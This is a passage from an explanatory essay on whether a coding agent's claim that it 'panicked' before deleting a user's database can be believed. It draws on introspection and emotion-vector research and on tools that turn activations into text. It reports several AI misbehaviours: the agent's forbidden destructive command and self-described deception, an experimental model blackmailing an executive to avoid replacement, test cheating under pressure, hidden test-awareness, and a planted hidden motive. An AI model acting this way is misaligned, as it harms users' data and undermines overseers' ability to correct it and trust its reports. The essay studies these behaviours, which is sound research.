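The experiment also shows how someone could mislead a model about its own intentions. Lindsey planted a false trace of an earlier intention, which made models take responsibility for words they had not chosen. No user can do that through a chat window, but the result shows that a model with access to its earlier state can still give an incorrect report of what happened.

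### Replications and doubts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that models could detect planted concepts across a variety of prompts, with moderate success and no false positives. Detection was strongest when the model wrote as the assistant it had learned to play in later training. This agrees with Lindsey's result that models without such training showed no net ability to detect planted concepts. The assistant role seems to help the model report its state, which complicates the idea that a report must be either role-play or introspection.

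Mahowald (2026) extensively replicated the detection experiment in large open models and found that they could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it. When they guessed, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. Wrong guesses came earlier in the response than correct ones.

This suggests that the confession may be partly true. The agent might have had some internal sign that its processing was unusual around the time of the push, and then described it with the word people most often use for a bad, hurried decision. "Panicked" would then correspond to "apple" in Mahowald's study. The comparison is loose because Mahowald studied planted concepts, not emotions, but it shows that a model could be right that it was in an unusual state and wrong about which one.

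Training can improve this kind of report. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small DeepSeek model, with 7 billion parameters, that correctly identified a brief injection of "volcano" although its training had never included that concept. Such training at least checks a model's reports against known states, and Replit's agent is not known to have had it.

Lindsey cautions that models never encounter planted vectors in normal use, so the results may not carry over to states that arise naturally. The mechanism behind the results could also be shallow and specialised. Opus 4.1 detected planted concepts best about two-thirds of the way through its layers, while the "bread" effect peaked just past the middle, which suggests different mechanisms. A model with both abilities might still be unable to explain why it ran a command.

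### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

None of the experiments described so far shows that a model can have a state resembling panic. The best evidence on that question comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, published on 2 April 2026, which reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotions that influence what it does. Anthropic calls these "functional emotions" and uses the term without claiming that the model does or does not feel anything.

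The researchers started with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, then fed the stories back in and recorded the activations to get a vector for each one. Then they checked whether the vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user described taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. When the researchers changed only the dose, raising it towards a lethal level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

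Some vectors also responded to events in a working session. The "surprised" vector spiked when a user referred to an attached contract that wasn't there. The "desperate" vector activated late in a coding session when the model noticed how much of its token budget it had used.

The researchers used two kinds of test to find out whether such states affect behaviour. In the first, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another system was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and that steering the other way lowered it to 0%. The version that Anthropic released rarely resorts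 to blackmail.

The second kind of test is more like a coding agent's ordinary work. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. "Desperate" was low on the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem. It fell once the tests passed. The model cheated in this way more often when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and less often when they strengthened "calm".

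The model's text didn't always reveal its internal state. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more often, with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical. A lack of visible alarm in the Replit agent's log would therefore not rule out such a state.

### Whether these states deserve the name of emotions

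The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross don't think Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors are emotions. They argue that having an emotion involves interpreting a situation in light of what matters to the individual, and reorganising how the individual responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and the change lasts for a while. In their view, Sonnet 4.5 partly meets the first condition. But its consistent vector for each emotion looks to them more like knowledge of a concept than an emotion, because brain studies find that the same human emotion produces varying patterns of activity.

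On the second condition, they write that Claude's representations alter its output like any other feature of the context, without narrowing its attention or speeding up its decisions. They base this on the fixed structure of the computation for each token, not on a measurement. This leaves some room for doubt, because a fixed structure can still direct attention differently depending on what is active. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where one concept seemed to work by changing where the model's attention was directed. Attention in this technical sense isn't the same as a person's attention, but researchers could at least measure whether a vector such as "afraid" narrows the model's attention.

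If strengthening an internal state makes an agent more likely to run a forbidden command, such as the one that deleted the database, that state is part of the cause, whether or not a psychologist would call it panic. Goldenberg and Gross's objection applies more directly to the agent's word "panicked", which suggests narrowed attention and a loss of control lasting at least a few moments. Anthropic's study doesn't establish anything like that in a model.

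### The case for a functional panic

These findings support a reasonable case that the confession was roughly true. The agent queried a database that should have contained records and got nothing back. In Sonnet 4.5, a missing document activated "surprised", and growing danger activated "afraid". If the earlier messages were still in its context window, Lemkin's agent could also read a long history of failure, including bugs that kept returning, complaints in capital letters, and its own admission of having been "lazy and deceptive". Repeated failure made "desperate" rise in the coding tests.

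Such states make shortcuts more likely, such as running a command that might repair the database without stopping to ask for permission. This could happen even if the agent had written nothing alarmed beforehand. Models acquire their emotion representations mainly from the human writing they first train on, so the Claude 4 models probably had similar ones. Opus 4 was also among the best models at using its earlier activations when asked about its own words, so some trace of the state could have influenced its explanation.

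Each of these steps is plausible, and the argument is strong enough that nobody should dismiss "I panicked" merely because a language model wrote it. But there is no direct evidence that any of them occurred in Lemkin's session. No one has published activations from it, and nothing indicates that anyone recorded them. The emotion study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than the ones reported in Lemkin's project, and the blackmail figures come from an unreleased version of it.

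The size of the effects is also hard to apply to the Replit case. The researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" vector, so the rise from 22% to 72% shows its effect at that strength, not in unaltered runs. Blackmail and cheating are also unusual for Claude, whereas coding agents routinely push schema changes. When a command is already likely, there is less need for an unusual internal state to explain it.

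It isn't clear whether panic would make an agent more or less likely to misbehave. Strengthening "desperate" increased blackmail, but so did weakening "nervous", which Anthropic interprets as a loss of hesitation. Strengthening "anger" moderately also increased blackmail, but at high levels the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. If the Replit agent's state was closer to nervousness than to desperation, the agent might have been more inclined to stop and ask Lemkin.

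Even if the agent was in a state like panic before the push, its later use of the word "panicked" wouldn't necessarily be a report of that state. It could have written the word only because the log made it a natural thing to write, and been right by luck. In Anthropic's study, the emotion vectors mostly represented the emotion relevant to what the model was writing or about to write, rather than a mood that lasted through the session. By the time Lemkin asked for an explanation, the active vectors would probably have suited an apology to an angry customer. To report the earlier state, the model would have had to retrieve it from the activations for tokens before the push, as it seems to do in the "bread" test.

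Combining the two methods could separate these possibilities. Researchers would take many identical copies of one session in which the push has already happened. They would strengthen "desperate" in some copies and "calm" in others at the point where the queries come back empty, and stop doing so before asking the agent why it ran the command. If the agent wrote "panicked" more often in the first group, its explanation would depend on its earlier state. If it wrote the word equally often in both, the word would be coming from the log and the question. A separate experiment, starting before the push, would show whether strengthening "desperate" makes the agent more likely to run it.

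### Translating activations into text

Measuring a vector works only if researchers already know which concept to look for. Newer tools are designed to describe in ordinary language whatever an activation contains. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces one built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation.

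The Replit agent's confession had no such check, because nothing penalised the agent for writing a motive that didn't match its activations. Even with the check, a description can contain enough correct information for a good reconstruction and still get details wrong. In one example from Anthropic, a description referred to a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Researchers can catch such an error by reading the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means.

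One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never wrote this down. The figure was below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. An agent that suspects a test may be more careful with data, which could make the deletion of Lemkin's database harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

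The tool is still far from settling a question of motive. In another trial, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and set an automated auditor to find it. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it. The tool helped, but the auditor still missed a deliberately planted motive at least 85% of the time. A passing state that affected one command would presumably be harder to find.

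Another type of tool lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, estimating them from how small changes in the activations would affect the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present as an early result an improved version that discards noisy estimates and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A list of concepts leaves less room for invented detail than a written description, but the investigator must work out how the concepts are connected.

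In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team was putting more effort into practical tools. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic had reported in May that its tool for translating activations into text writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. Its translations may also include invented details. A translation consistent with "I panicked" would therefore be useful supporting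 evidence, and an inconsistent one would be a reason for suspicion, but neither would establish whether the claim was true without a steering experiment.

Such a check might still be possible for the Replit agent, because a model that processes the same text again produces nearly the same activations. If Replit kept the full session and Anthropic kept the model, the two companies could run the model on the text up to the push command and examine its activations, though they would need a translation tool trained for that model. The informative tokens are those between the empty query results and the command. Signs of panic in the activations for the confession would prove very little, because the agent was writing about panic at the time.
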